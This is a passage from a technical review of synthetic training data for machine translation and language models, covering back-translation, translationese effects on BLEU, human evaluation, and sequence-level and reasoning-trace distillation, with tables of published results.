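after putting both terms on the same scale. They set γ to 0.2 and then either took the candidate with the highest score or drew one at random, favoring high scores. The random version gave 35.0 BLEU for German to English, 30.9 for English to German and 36.3 for Russian to English. These scores are 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than the better of sampling and beam search for each pair.

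The formula suggests a simpler reason for the gain. With a γ of 0.2, the score before rescaling is 0.2 log P(x) + 0.6 log P(x | y), so it favors candidates that are both natural sentences and probable translations. In practice, the method samples widely and then avoids the worst results, much as nucleus sampling does.

### Varied words and varied sentence structures

Sampling changes both the words and the structure of a sentence. In *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022) tested which kind of variety is more useful. They trained systems in both directions for English–Turkish, where they had 202,000 human-translated sentence pairs, and English–Icelandic, where they had about 4 million. As synthetic sources, they used three different translations of each of 3 million sentences.

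They generated these translations with beam search, unrestricted sampling and nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.95. They also designed a fourth method to vary mainly the sentence structure. It produced each of the three translations with a different version of the reverse system, fine-tuned on human pairs whose English had a particular sentence pattern. This method could produce only English sources because it needed a good parser.

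Burchell and colleagues measured lexical diversity as 100 minus the BLEU score between translations of the same sentence. They measured syntactic diversity by replacing the words in the parse trees with a dummy token and computing how different the trees were. Both measures run from 0 to 100 in this table, which covers the English sources.

| Method | Lexical, from Turkish | Syntactic, from Turkish | Lexical, from Icelandic | Syntactic, from Icelandic |
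|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 30.7 | 72.2 | 22.8 | 65.7 |
| Sentence patterns | 42.3 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 99.4 |
| Nucleus sampling | 78.9 | 95.9 | 88.9 | 98.7 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 83.5 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 99.4 |

Nucleus sampling nearly always gave the best final system. On average it added 2.88 BLEU points to the score from training on human pairs alone, compared with 2.24 for the beam-search baseline. Unrestricted sampling usually did slightly worse than nucleus sampling, even though its output was more varied. The sentence-pattern method scored lower than the sampling methods, and Burchell and colleagues conclude that lexical diversity probably matters more than syntactic diversity.

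The nucleus-sampling systems had 9 million synthetic pairs and the baseline had 3 million, so comparing 2.88 with 2.24 isn't a fair test of decoding. But Burchell and colleagues also trained systems on beam-search translations of 9 million different sentences, and both kinds of sampling often beat these too. Three varied back-translations of one human sentence were therefore often more useful than one back-translation each of three sentences. Burchell and colleagues suggest that the variety keeps the system from overfitting.

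The evidence that variety in words matters more than variety in structure is weaker. When translating from Turkish, the sentence-pattern method produced less of both than nucleus sampling, so either could explain its lower final score. Only the Icelandic data allows a reasonable comparison, because the two methods produced almost the same variety in structure there. Even there, forcing a sentence pattern on every translation may have made some of them less accurate.

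A high lexical score can also reflect mistakes. When translating Icelandic into English, unrestricted sampling produced 12 million different "words", many of which the system had invented by joining fragments. Beam search produced 0.41 million. Nucleus sampling produced 5.6 million, so it also invented many words, but it excluded enough bad ones to do better overall.

### Sixty languages

The experiments so far cover only a few languages, most of them with plenty of parallel data. In *An Extensive Exploration of Back-Translation in 60 Languages*, McNamee and Duh (2023) trained systems to translate from 60 languages into English, with between 318,000 and 33 million human-translated sentence pairs per language. They back-translated the same 7 million English news sentences into every language but did not compare decoding methods.

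BLEU rose in all 60 languages, and the gain was statistically significant in all but Serbian. Languages with over 10 million human-translated sentence pairs typically gained 1 to 2 points, those with 1 to 10 million gained about 5 on average, and those with under a million gained about 8. Gujarati, with 410,000 pairs, rose from 14.6 to 29.4.

Back-translation could help even when the reverse system was poor. The reverse systems scored very low for about a fifth of the languages, including Kannada and Burmese, but back-translation still roughly doubled the final scores for those two. This fits the experiment by Edunov and colleagues, in which even the systems trained on 80,000 sentence pairs gained from source sentences generated by beam search.

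Back-translation can help even when it produces flawed source sentences. For example, the name Vasco da Gama never occurred in the human-translated Kazakh–English pairs but occurred eight times in the added English sentences. The reverse system wrote it correctly in Kazakh only once and produced some partly correct versions, but the final system still learned to translate it.

McNamee and Duh also trained simple language models on the source-language side of the data. Adding the synthetic sentences made these models worse at predicting human text, raising their average perplexity from 75 to 85, although the same sentences were useful for training systems to translate from that language.

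More synthetic text did no harm in the range tested. In six languages, as few as 500,000 synthetic sentence pairs helped, and scores changed little between 4 million and 14 million pairs. For Panjabi, 14 million pairs was about 40 times the amount of human data.

The reverse system can itself be improved with a first round of back-translation, then used to generate new source sentences. Doing this raised the score in 11 of 13 languages, by as much as 4.4 points for Kannada, but lowered it by 0.9 for Khmer. The gains were large mainly for languages with little human data.

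The test sentences in the other languages were translations from English, so the experiments don't show how much the systems would gain on text originally written in those languages.

### Back-translation with large language models

Back-translation is still in use. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages and calls back-translation a standard technique. To build the system's training data, the developers back-translated text with both the NLLB translation system and Llama, then estimated the quality of the resulting pairs.

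Developers also use models to write the target side of the training data. To train its TranslateGemma translation models, Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each selected source text 128 times, according to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). A program that estimates translation quality then chose the best versions for training. Language models now write well enough in many languages to make this practical, but they still write poorly in others.

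Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested what works best when a model knows little of a language. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1,000 human sentence pairs, and 40,000 sentences in English and another 40,000 in the other language. During training, the model translated sentences from each language and learned to recover the original human sentence from its own translation.

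They compared this with continued pretraining, in which the model first trains on the same 80,000 sentences, treated as ordinary text, and then on the human pairs. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural model trained to rate translations.

| Training | English–Odia | Odia–English | English–Swahili | Swahili–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 42.05 | 45.24 | 42.12 | 60.05 |
| 10,000 pairs | 64.33 | 61.51 | 57.38 | 66.11 |
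| 1,000 pairs and continued pretraining | 58.67 | 57.33 | 46.53 | 67.16 |
| 1,000 pairs and sampled back-translations | 66.34 | 54.94 | 62.92 | 62.65 |
| 1,000 pairs and beam-search back-translations | 72.62 | 63.04 | 67.15 | 68.56 |

Beam search beat sampling in every case, even though the sampling was cautious, with a temperature of 0.3 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. On a second test set, beam search's advantage for Odia was 5.4 points when translating from English and 13.1 when translating into English. The synthetic sources for translating into English are in Odia, which the model writes badly. These results agree with the 80,000-pair experiment from 2018. A larger model that writes better Odia might benefit from sampling, but Bathla and colleagues tested only models of this size.

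They also tried self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own translations as targets. After three rounds, 99% of its translations into Odia contained no Odia script, and most were in English. Its score on ChrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, fell from 7.2 to 0.5. Back-translation without any human pairs raised the same score to 19.4. Neither method used human pairs in this comparison, so the main difference was whether the model learned to produce human text or its own.

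People also preferred translations from the system trained with back-translations. Three annotators ranked translations of 110 English sentences into Odia and another 110 into Sanskrit. In both languages, all three ranked the system trained on 1,000 pairs and sampled back-translations above the one trained on 10,000 human pairs, though the differences in average rank were small.

The quality of the human text matters too. When Bathla and colleagues replaced their Odia and English sentences with web text from one large collection, sampled back-translation still improved translation into Odia but lowered the score for Odia to English from 45.24 to 40.96.

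In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) studied Romansh, a Swiss language with six written varieties. They used a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate training data for a smaller translation system. Gemini translates well from Romansh into German, but when asked for a particular Romansh variety, it often produces another.

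For German to Romansh, the small system averaged 29.2 BLEU without synthetic data. Adding human German sentences with Gemini's Romansh translations as targets lowered the average to between 26.6 and 26.8. Back-translation, which adds human Romansh sentences with Gemini's German translations as sources, raised it to 42.5, compared with 32.7 for direct translation by Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and stronger model. For Sutsilvan, the variety with the fewest speakers, synthetic targets lowered the score from 29.2 to about 12, while back-translation raised it to 40.6.

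Synthetic targets did harm largely because of the wrong variety of Romansh, not because their language was repetitive. Vamvas and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so they did not test whether more varied sources would have helped.

Their Romansh-to-German results show that human targets aren't always better. Back-translation, which here pairs human German targets with Gemini's unreliable Romansh, scored at best 91.4 on COMET, another neural rating of translations. Training on human Romansh sources with Gemini's German as targets scored 92.4. Gemini writes much better German than Romansh, so accurate synthetic targets were more useful than human targets with inaccurate sources.

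## Whether back-translation's gains depend on translated test sentences

Many of the BLEU scores in the last section come from test sets of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. From 2014 to 2018, half of the inputs in these test sets were human translations. A system trained on simple, machine-translated sources might do well on such inputs without getting better at translating ordinary writing.

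### One sentence pair, two tests

Translators are expensive, so the organizers used each sentence pair to test both directions. Riley and colleagues give the example of "Your first 10,000 is tax free." One of their systems translated it as "Votre première tranche de 10 000 est libre d'impôt", which copies the English phrase word for word. French documents rarely use "libre d'impôt" and prefer "pas imposable" ("not taxable"). Suppose that a human translator had written the literal version and the pair had gone into a test set:

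| Test | Input | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | Natural English | Translated French |
| French to English | Translated French | Natural English |

In the French-to-English test, the literal French is easy to translate back into "tax free". If a French writer had used "pas imposable", "tax free" would have been harder to recover. The test also has the same form as a back-translated training pair, with translated French as the input and natural English as the target.

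Human ratings confirm that translated inputs are easier. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, examined ratings of the systems that entered WMT in 2017 and 2018. In each of 16 translation directions, over 92% of the systems had higher average ratings on translated inputs than on original ones. The average difference on a 100-point scale was between 1.65 points (Russian to English) and 18.04 points (English to Latvian). Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, also found that translated inputs inflated ratings, especially in directions where the best systems were weaker.

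Including translated test sentences can change a study's conclusion. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese-to-English system translated as well as people. When Graham and colleagues split the ratings by input type, human translations led the best machine system by 67.1 to 64.8 on natural inputs, but the best system led by 73.8 to 70.0 on translated ones. Each half had only about 90 different sentences, too few to settle the question.

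### BLEU on natural and translated inputs

In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) tested whether back-translation helps with both translated and original test sentences. They trained systems between English and German on 5.2 million human sentence pairs, and between English and French on 32.8 million. They then added 25 million sentences back-translated with beam search.

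BLEU on natural inputs fell by 0.9 to 12.1 points across every test set and direction. On translated inputs it usually rose, by as much as 10.4 points. An overall score can hide this difference. On the 2018 German-to-English test set, it rose by 4.6 points even though the score on natural inputs fell by 1.0.

Tagging the back-translated sources removed most of the loss. With the tag, scores on natural inputs changed by between −1.0 and +1.5 points, and translated inputs still gained up to 7.0. Marie and colleagues also tagged the test inputs, which lowered BLEU by 2.0 to 11.1 points on natural inputs but raised it on translated inputs in six of eight test sets. The system had evidently learned to associate the tag with translated text in general, including translations by people.

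Results were different when human data was scarce. With 200,000 human pairs and a million back-translations, BLEU rose in every test, by 0.7 to 12.4 points on natural inputs and 2.1 to 21.1 on translated ones. The test inputs in McNamee and Duh's 60-language study were all translations from English. Given these results, the study's languages with little parallel data would probably have gained on natural text too, though perhaps by less.

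Burchell and colleagues also split their English–Turkish and English–Icelandic test sets into translated and natural inputs. All their back-translation methods gave larger percentage gains on the translated inputs. Nucleus sampling seemed the least affected, perhaps because a system is less likely to overfit to varied source sentences.

### When human raters disagree with BLEU

Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with forward translation and had people rate the resulting translations. They trained French-to-English systems on 35.8 million human-translated sentence pairs plus either 49.8 million English sentences with synthetic French sources (back-translation) or 46.1 million French sentences with synthetic English targets (forward translation). They generated the synthetic text by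 sampling from a recurrent network.

Four native English speakers rated translations of 1,008 sentences for fluency and adequacy (how much of the content a translation keeps), each on a scale from 1 to 5. The BLEU scores below are averages over the test sets from 2008 to 2013.

| Measure | Input | Human pairs only | With back-translation | With forward translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Natural | 37.25 | 36.03 | 37.95 |
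| BLEU | Translated | 35.20 | 39.45 | 33.58 |
| Fluency | Natural | 3.87 | 4.05 | 3.60 |
| Fluency | Translated | 3.96 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Adequacy | Natural | 4.18 | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Adequacy | Translated | 4.05 | 4.14 | 3.98 |

On natural inputs, forward translation had the highest BLEU score but the lowest fluency rating, and back-translation had the reverse. Adequacy did not differ significantly on these inputs, so the raters preferred back-translation for how its English read. They often disagreed on individual sentences, but the differences in fluency were highly significant. Sampling may have hurt the forward-translation system, because it put errors into the English that the system learned to write.

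In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison with professional translators. They tested four translation directions, with 500 natural and 500 translated inputs in each. The translators saw the source sentence and scored each translation from 1 to 100 for correctness and completeness, without knowing which system had produced it.

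The raters scored the back-translation systems significantly higher in all four directions, for both natural and translated inputs. The advantage was 0.10 to 0.31 standard deviations on natural inputs and 0.07 to 0.11 on translated ones. Back-translation therefore helped at least as much with natural inputs as with translated ones, even though BLEU on natural inputs fell in three of the four directions.

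BLEU and human raters had already disagreed in similar ways at the WMT competitions. In 2018, a system trained on sampled back-translations ranked first in the human evaluation but sixth by BLEU. In 2019, a system that made heavy use of back-translation ranked first with the raters but eighth by BLEU.

### Why the reference matters more than the input

Ordinary test sets pair each natural sentence with a translation, so when the input is translated, the reference is natural. A BLEU gain that appears only on translated inputs could therefore come from the translated input or from the natural reference. Edunov and colleagues separated these two effects by having professionals translate some of the sentences a second time.

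For each natural input, a translator turned the reference back into the source language, which gave a translated version of the input with the same content and reference. For each translated input, a translator translated it to produce a second reference, so the researchers could score the same system output against both natural and translated text. The table gives the change in BLEU from adding back-translation.

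| Input | Reference | English–German | German–English | English–Russian | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Translated | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Translated version of the same sentences | Translated | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| Translated | Natural | +7.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
| The same translated inputs | Translated | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

Replacing natural test inputs with translated ones barely changed the effect of back-translation. Scores rose by 6 to 12 points for systems with and without back-translation, partly because translators had produced the new inputs by translating the references. The rise was only 0.3 to 0.9 points larger for systems with back-translation.

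For Russian to English, back-translation raised the BLEU score by 8.5 points when the reference was natural English. When the reference was instead a human translation of the Russian, the score for the same output fell by 5.7 points. The large BLEU gains therefore depend on natural references, and in ordinary test sets only translated inputs have them.

Edunov and colleagues attribute this to the style of the systems' output. Training on millions of additional human-written target sentences makes a system's output more like a native author's writing. If the reference is translationese, this improves BLEU little or not at all, because the more natural wording may share fewer word sequences with the reference.

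To test this, they had two English-to-German systems, one trained with back-translation and one without, translate 76 million sentences each, then trained a separate language model on each system's output. Both models predicted translated German about equally well, with perplexities of 36.8 and 37.2. On natural German, the model trained on the back-translation system's output had a perplexity of 57.4, compared with 82.2 for the other. Back-translation had made the output more like natural German without making it less like translated German. Native speakers who saw only the translations also found the back-translation system's output more fluent, by 50 votes to 33 for German and 37 to 21 for Russian.

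Riley and colleagues found the same conflict between style and BLEU without using back-translation. They used a classifier to label the French side of each English–French training pair as original or translated, then trained one system that could write in either style. On natural English inputs, the translated style scored 44.6 BLEU and the natural style 41.5. Raters preferred the natural style for fluency 30.7% of the time and the translated style 24.2%, and the rest were ties. Adequacy was about the same. The same system produced both sets of translations with only the style tag changed, so the 3.1-point gap can't reflect different training data.

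Subject matter may also contribute to the BLEU gains. Bogoychev and Sennrich point out that French newspapers cover topics such as Quebec elections, while the English news in the test sets is mostly American or international. Back-translating English news trains a French-to-English system on the topics in English news, and French test sentences translated from English cover those topics too.

To compare the effects of subject and style, they took English news that people had translated into French and had a machine translate it back. This text had the subjects of English news but the style of a translation. A language model trained on natural English and another trained on machine-translated French news predicted the text almost equally well, with perplexities of 98.0 and 99.7, so subject and style both seem to matter. In the German and Russian experiments, however, style was probably more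 important. Familiarity with the subject should have raised scores against both references, but most or all of the gain disappeared when the reference was a translation.

### Losses that may be real

Human ratings show that back-translation can improve translations of natural text even when BLEU falls, but they don't show that every drop in BLEU is harmless. Edunov and colleagues had people rate systems that lost at most 2.6 BLEU points on natural text, and their English-to-German system had trained on source sentences generated by sampling. Marie and colleagues used untagged source sentences generated by beam search and found losses of up to 12.1 points, but did not have people rate the translations. Untagged back-translations can teach a system to translate too literally, so some of those losses may reflect worse translations.

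The size of the loss probably depends on how developers generate the sources. Both French-to-English studies used the test sets from 2008 to 2012. Marie and colleagues found that beam-search sources lowered BLEU on natural inputs by an average of 4.9 points. Bogoychev and Sennrich, who added about twice as many sentences, found that sources sampled from a Transformer lowered it by 2.4 points. The systems differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that sampling's advantage over beam search in the 2018 experiments was not limited to translated inputs.

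It is also uncertain how much back-translation improves accuracy. The professional translators were asked to judge correctness and completeness, but even careful raters may score a fluent translation higher. The four native speakers in the French study rated adequacy separately and found no significant difference on natural inputs.

When human evaluation isn't possible, Edunov and colleagues recommend supplementing BLEU with a language model's perplexity, as a measure of fluency. The language model must not train on the text that the developers back-translated, or it will favor the system trained on the same sentences. In their tests, the back-translation systems had lower perplexity in all four translation directions. But repetitive, conventional text also has low perplexity, so this measure could favor a system whose writing had become less varied.

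### Test sets since 2019

Graham and colleagues recommended removing translated inputs from test sets, and WMT did so for its news competition in 2019. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that every source text in the 2025 competition was originally written in the source language. The organizers also used a program to select the news, speech and social media texts that seemed hardest to translate.

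With natural inputs, however, the reference has to be a translation, and BLEU missed the benefit of back-translation in that situation. Newer automatic measures can also be misleading. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse in the official results, which were based on errors marked by professional annotators. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so a reference is not necessarily better than the output it is used to judge.

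References have since moved further from natural text. WMT (2026) announced that in its 2026 task on automatic evaluation, some language pairs would probably have no reference, and the others would have machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected. *In the Blind* (2026) describes one set of machine-built references, which annotators rated alongside the competing systems. Toral found that corrected machine translations keep some of the machine's style, so measuring similarity to them may favor systems that write in the same way.

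This problem is greater for models that learn to write synthetic text. Back-translation systems learn to produce human sentences, so translated references tend to understate their quality. The forward-translation system learned to produce machine-translated English. It got the highest BLEU score on natural inputs, where the references were translations, but raters found its output the least fluent. A language model trained on another model's answers could likewise score misleadingly high if the test's reference answers came from a similar model. Testing such a model on human text can give a different result, as it did for the smaller Llama model that Schaffelder and Gatt trained on Llama's own answers.

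## Distillation, where simpler training text helps

Like forward translation, distillation trains a system to produce model-generated text, yet that system often translates better than one trained on the human-written text it replaces. Simpler training text helps most when the learner is weak, the human data is noisy, or the task needs only one adequate answer.

### One translation for each sentence

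Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted translation systems small enough to run on a phone. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a large system, the teacher, on human sentence pairs.
2. Have the teacher translate the source side of those pairs with beam search.
3. Train a small system, the student, on the human sources and the teacher's translations.

Ideally, the student would match the probability q(t | s) that the teacher gives to every possible translation t of a source sentence s. That means lowering

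loss = −Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where p is the student's probability. Nobody can list every translation, so Kim and Rush keep only the one that beam search finds. What remains is the ordinary training loss, with the teacher's translation in place of the human one.

They tested the method on 4 million English–German pairs. The teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million.

| Measure | Teacher | Student trained on human translations | Student trained on the teacher's translations |
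|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, greedy search | 17.7 | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| BLEU, beam search | 19.5 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Perplexity on human translations | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.7 |
| Average probability of the greedy output | 1.3% | 0.9% | 16.9% |

The distilled student translated better but became much worse at predicting what human translators write. Kim and Rush suggest that a small network wastes parameters on modeling every way of translating a sentence, and that distillation lets it model only a few. The last row fits this explanation. Because one translation is now clearly the most probable, the student hardly needs beam search, and with greedy search it ran ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search. BLEU's bias against varied wording may account for part of the gain in translation quality.

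The student was also trained on the output of a better system. When Burlot and Yvon trained a system on its own forward translations, the gain was under a point.

### "Danke Dank"

Varied translations cause the most trouble for non-autoregressive systems. These systems are fast because they predict all the words of a translation at once, but this means they predict each word independently of the others. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) compares such a system to a panel of translators who each supply one word without consulting their colleagues.

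Their example is "Thank you", which can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. If each makes up half of the training examples, the system learns to give "Danke" and "Vielen" a 50% probability each as the first word, and "schön" and "Dank" the same as the second. If it draws the two words independently, half of its translations will be "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön", which are both wrong. A system that writes word by word avoids this, because once it has written "Danke" it can give "schön" all the probability.

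Conditional entropy measures how much the translation y varies for a given source x:

H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

For two equally likely translations, this is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If a teacher always writes "Vielen Dank", the result is 0 bits and the conflict disappears. "Vielen Dank" is no simpler than "Danke schön", so the whole benefit comes from consistency.

### Matching the data to the learner

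Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, made the conflict more extreme by training systems to translate English into German, French or Spanish without specifying which. A word-by-word system wrote each translation in one language, while a non-autoregressive system mixed words from several. Training the second system on the first one's output made it much more likely to keep to one language.

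To measure the effect in ordinary corpora, they used a program that matches source words with their translations. Their measure of complexity is the average conditional entropy over the N different source words:

complexity = (1/N) Σₓ H(y | x)

Low complexity is not enough, since a corpus that gave every sentence the same translation would score 0 and teach nothing. They therefore also measured how far the distilled data departs from the human data:

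distance = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵧ P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

P is the share of each translation in the human data and Q is its share in the distilled data. A smaller distance between P and Q means the distilled data is more faithful.

They then had one teacher translate the English–German training data in four ways and trained their simplest non-autoregressive student on each version.

| Teacher's decoding method | Complexity | Distance from human data | Student's BLEU |
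|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 3.62 | 3.35 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the top ten words | 2.41 | 2.93 | 14.6 |
| Greedy search | 1.96 | 2.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 2.95 | 19.5 |

Human translations, which gave the student a score of 11.4, were better training data than translations from unrestricted sampling but worse than the other three kinds. Sampling often gave the best results in back-translation, but there the new system received the sampled text only as input, whereas here the student had to learn to produce it. The last three versions are about equally faithful, which suggests that complexity caused the difference in scores, although a word-level measure of faithfulness can miss errors in whole sentences.

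Zhou and colleagues also compared four teachers, with 16 to 218 million parameters, and seven students. Larger teachers produced more complex and more faithful translations. The weakest student learned best from a teacher with 37 million parameters, while the Levenshtein Transformer, one of the strongest students, learned best from the largest teacher. In general, students that did better on human data learned best from more complex training data.

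The weakest student had more parameters (71 million) than the Levenshtein Transformer (66 million), so "capacity" in this result doesn't mean size. The Levenshtein Transformer revises its translation in several passes, so it can make the words agree with one another.

A larger teacher also translates better, so comparing teachers of different sizes can't isolate the effect of complexity. Zhou and colleagues came closer by repeatedly retraining a teacher of fixed size on the previous version's translations. The teacher's BLEU score hardly changed, but its translations became less complex, and by the sixth round the weakest student had gained 2 BLEU points. For the Levenshtein Transformer, they instead made the data more faithful by choosing whichever of the teacher's top three translations was closest to the human one. This raised the model's score from 26.9 to 27.3.

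Distilled translations also follow the source's word order more closely, which might explain the gains equally well. *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) rearranged English sentences to match the word order of their German translations, in both training and test data. Distillation raised the Levenshtein Transformer's score by 2.4 points with normal word order but lowered it by 0.6 with the rearranged sentences. Distillation therefore seems to help mainly by making it easier to learn which English word each German word comes from.

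In another test, they chose distilled translations with more regular word order but more varied vocabulary, and scores fell by up to a point. They conclude that vocabulary matters more than word order. But the vocabulary was only slightly more varied (0.19 against 0.17 on a measure where human data scored 0.36), and choosing translations for their word order may have selected worse ones.

### Repairing noisy pairs

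Some "parallel" data comes from a program that matches existing sentences, rather than from translation. The WikiMatrix corpus pairs Wikipedia sentences that seemed to mean the same thing, but the matches can be wrong. In one pair, a man died in Athens according to the Greek sentence and in London according to the English one.

Briakou and Carpuat (2022), in *Can Synthetic Translations Improve Bitext Quality?*, trained systems on the corpus's 750,585 Greek–English pairs and used them to translate the same pairs in both directions. This gave each pair two synthetic versions, one with new English and one with new Greek. They used a classifier to compare these with the original, and replaced the original if the two sentences in a synthetic version were clearly closer to each other in meaning. They replaced half of the pairs this way.

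| | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Change in complexity | −14.9% | −27.0% |
| Change in number of different words | −2.4% | −1.3% |
| BLEU when translating into this language, original pairs | 28.15 | 27.08 |
| BLEU when translating into this language, revised pairs | 29.63 | 27.89 |

Lower complexity alone probably didn't cause these gains. When Briakou and Carpuat replaced every pair with a synthetic version, the results ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.4. Accuracy mattered more, and much of the lost variety was error. Three bilingual speakers who judged a sample preferred the synthetic translations to the originals 60% of the time overall, and 87.5% of the time when the classifier had scored them clearly higher.

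The revision also worsened the gender imbalance among pronouns in the English text. Masculine pronouns, already four times as common as feminine ones, became 4.7% more frequent, while feminine ones became 3.1% less frequent.

### What students lose

A teacher's mistakes with rare words pass to its students. *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Newmarket, an English town whose name occurs three times in the Chinese–English training data. The human translations are right each time, but the teacher wrote "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite", so the distilled data never contains the correct name.

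Ordinary word-by-word systems have the same problem. In this English–German comparison, accuracy is the average probability a system assigns to the correct translation of a rare word.

| Student | Training translations | BLEU | Accuracy on rare words | Share of rare words in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard size | Human | 27.3 | 72.5% | 9.2% |
| Standard size | Distilled | 27.8 | 68.4% | 7.8% |
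| Small | Human | 21.6 | 61.8% | 10.7% |
| Small | Distilled | 23.5 | 59.3% | 7.1% |

The small student gained 1.9 BLEU points and the standard one 0.5, which is consistent with simpler data mainly helping weak models. Both became less accurate on rare words. BLEU can still rise because rare words make up little of the text, but they include many of the names and technical terms that a reader can't guess.

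Human data can repair much of this damage. Ding and colleagues had a non-autoregressive student learn word translations from the human pairs during the first half of its training. Its accuracy on rare words rose from 68.4% to 72.4%, and its BLEU score from 27.0 to 27.8. Simply mixing human and distilled pairs gave a BLEU score of 27.2, and tagging the two kinds gave 27.4. *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (2021) reports that bringing back the original data also helps word-by-word systems trained by distillation.

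Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for rarer failures in five translation directions. The students translated better overall than systems of the same size trained on human data, and on the noisiest training pairs they translated better than their teachers too. But compared with the same-size systems, the students produced 31% more translations that got stuck repeating a phrase, such as "in der Regel in der Regel". They also more often reproduced a memorized training translation after seeing only part of the source sentence.

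Both failures are uncommon in all of these systems, and average scores can hide them. Briefly fine-tuning the teacher on 500,000 high-quality pairs before distillation reduced the students' repetitive translations by 59%.

### Small language models and reasoning traces

Developers now often distill reasoning traces, the worked solutions that a language model writes before its final answer. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 math problems. One teacher wrote concise solutions, and another wrote long ones in which it reconsidered its steps. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five math tests.

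| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Qwen student with 3 billion parameters scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones, which was higher than its score with either kind alone.

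This resembles the results of Zhou and colleagues, but the property that changes here is length. Short solutions are easier for a student model to imitate, and nothing here shows that they are less varied. The two teachers also differed in ways other than the length of their solutions.

In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled the difference more finely by averaging the weights of a short-answer model and a reasoning model in different proportions. As teachers, the blended models wrote solutions of intermediate length, and students with 3 billion parameters usually learned best from one of these blends.

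Small students may do badly when trained on long solutions partly because they reach the length limit before finishing their answers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also used blended teachers, with students of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as the teachers' solutions became shorter, but mostly because more of the students' answers finished within the limit. In 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the trained student scored below its untrained version, so even the best of several distilled datasets can be worse than no distillation. Fuller training might do better, because the researchers trained only small add-on weights, to study what students store.

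Other recent work disputes that small students need weaker teachers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the mismatch doesn't always occur and that a stronger teacher's advantages can outweigh it, largely because such a teacher supplies more training data. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) finds no simple rule based on teacher size or model family. A teacher with 32 billion parameters often produced better students than teachers with 235 or 671 billion.

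Shortening the training text can also make it less useful. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports on student models trained to carry out tasks on websites. They completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning traces and 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed. Cutting off each block of reasoning lowered the figure further, to 31.0% at 500 characters and 26.8% at 250, probably because the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

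### When one answer is enough

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, illustrate what a weak student model gains and loses from distillation, using data points in eight separate clusters. The student could represent only one cluster. It placed that cluster in the middle when trained on all the points, though there was almost no real data there. When trained on the output of a teacher that concentrated on one region, it described that region well and ignored the rest.

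The quality of the student's output, measured by the average log probability of its samples under the true distribution, rose from −20.26 to −0.70. Coverage, the average log probability that the student gave to real data, fell from −2.64 to −42.45. Small language models showed the same trade-off, as did Kim and Rush's student, which translated better but had worse perplexity.

The loss of coverage matters little to someone who needs one good translation or one correct proof. Even in mathematics, though, *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a partial solution often has several valid next steps, while sequence-level distillation trains the student on only one. The loss matters more for stories. For example, fine-tuning on synthetic answers made Olmo 3's stories more alike.

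## Pretraining language models on simplified, translated and rephrased text

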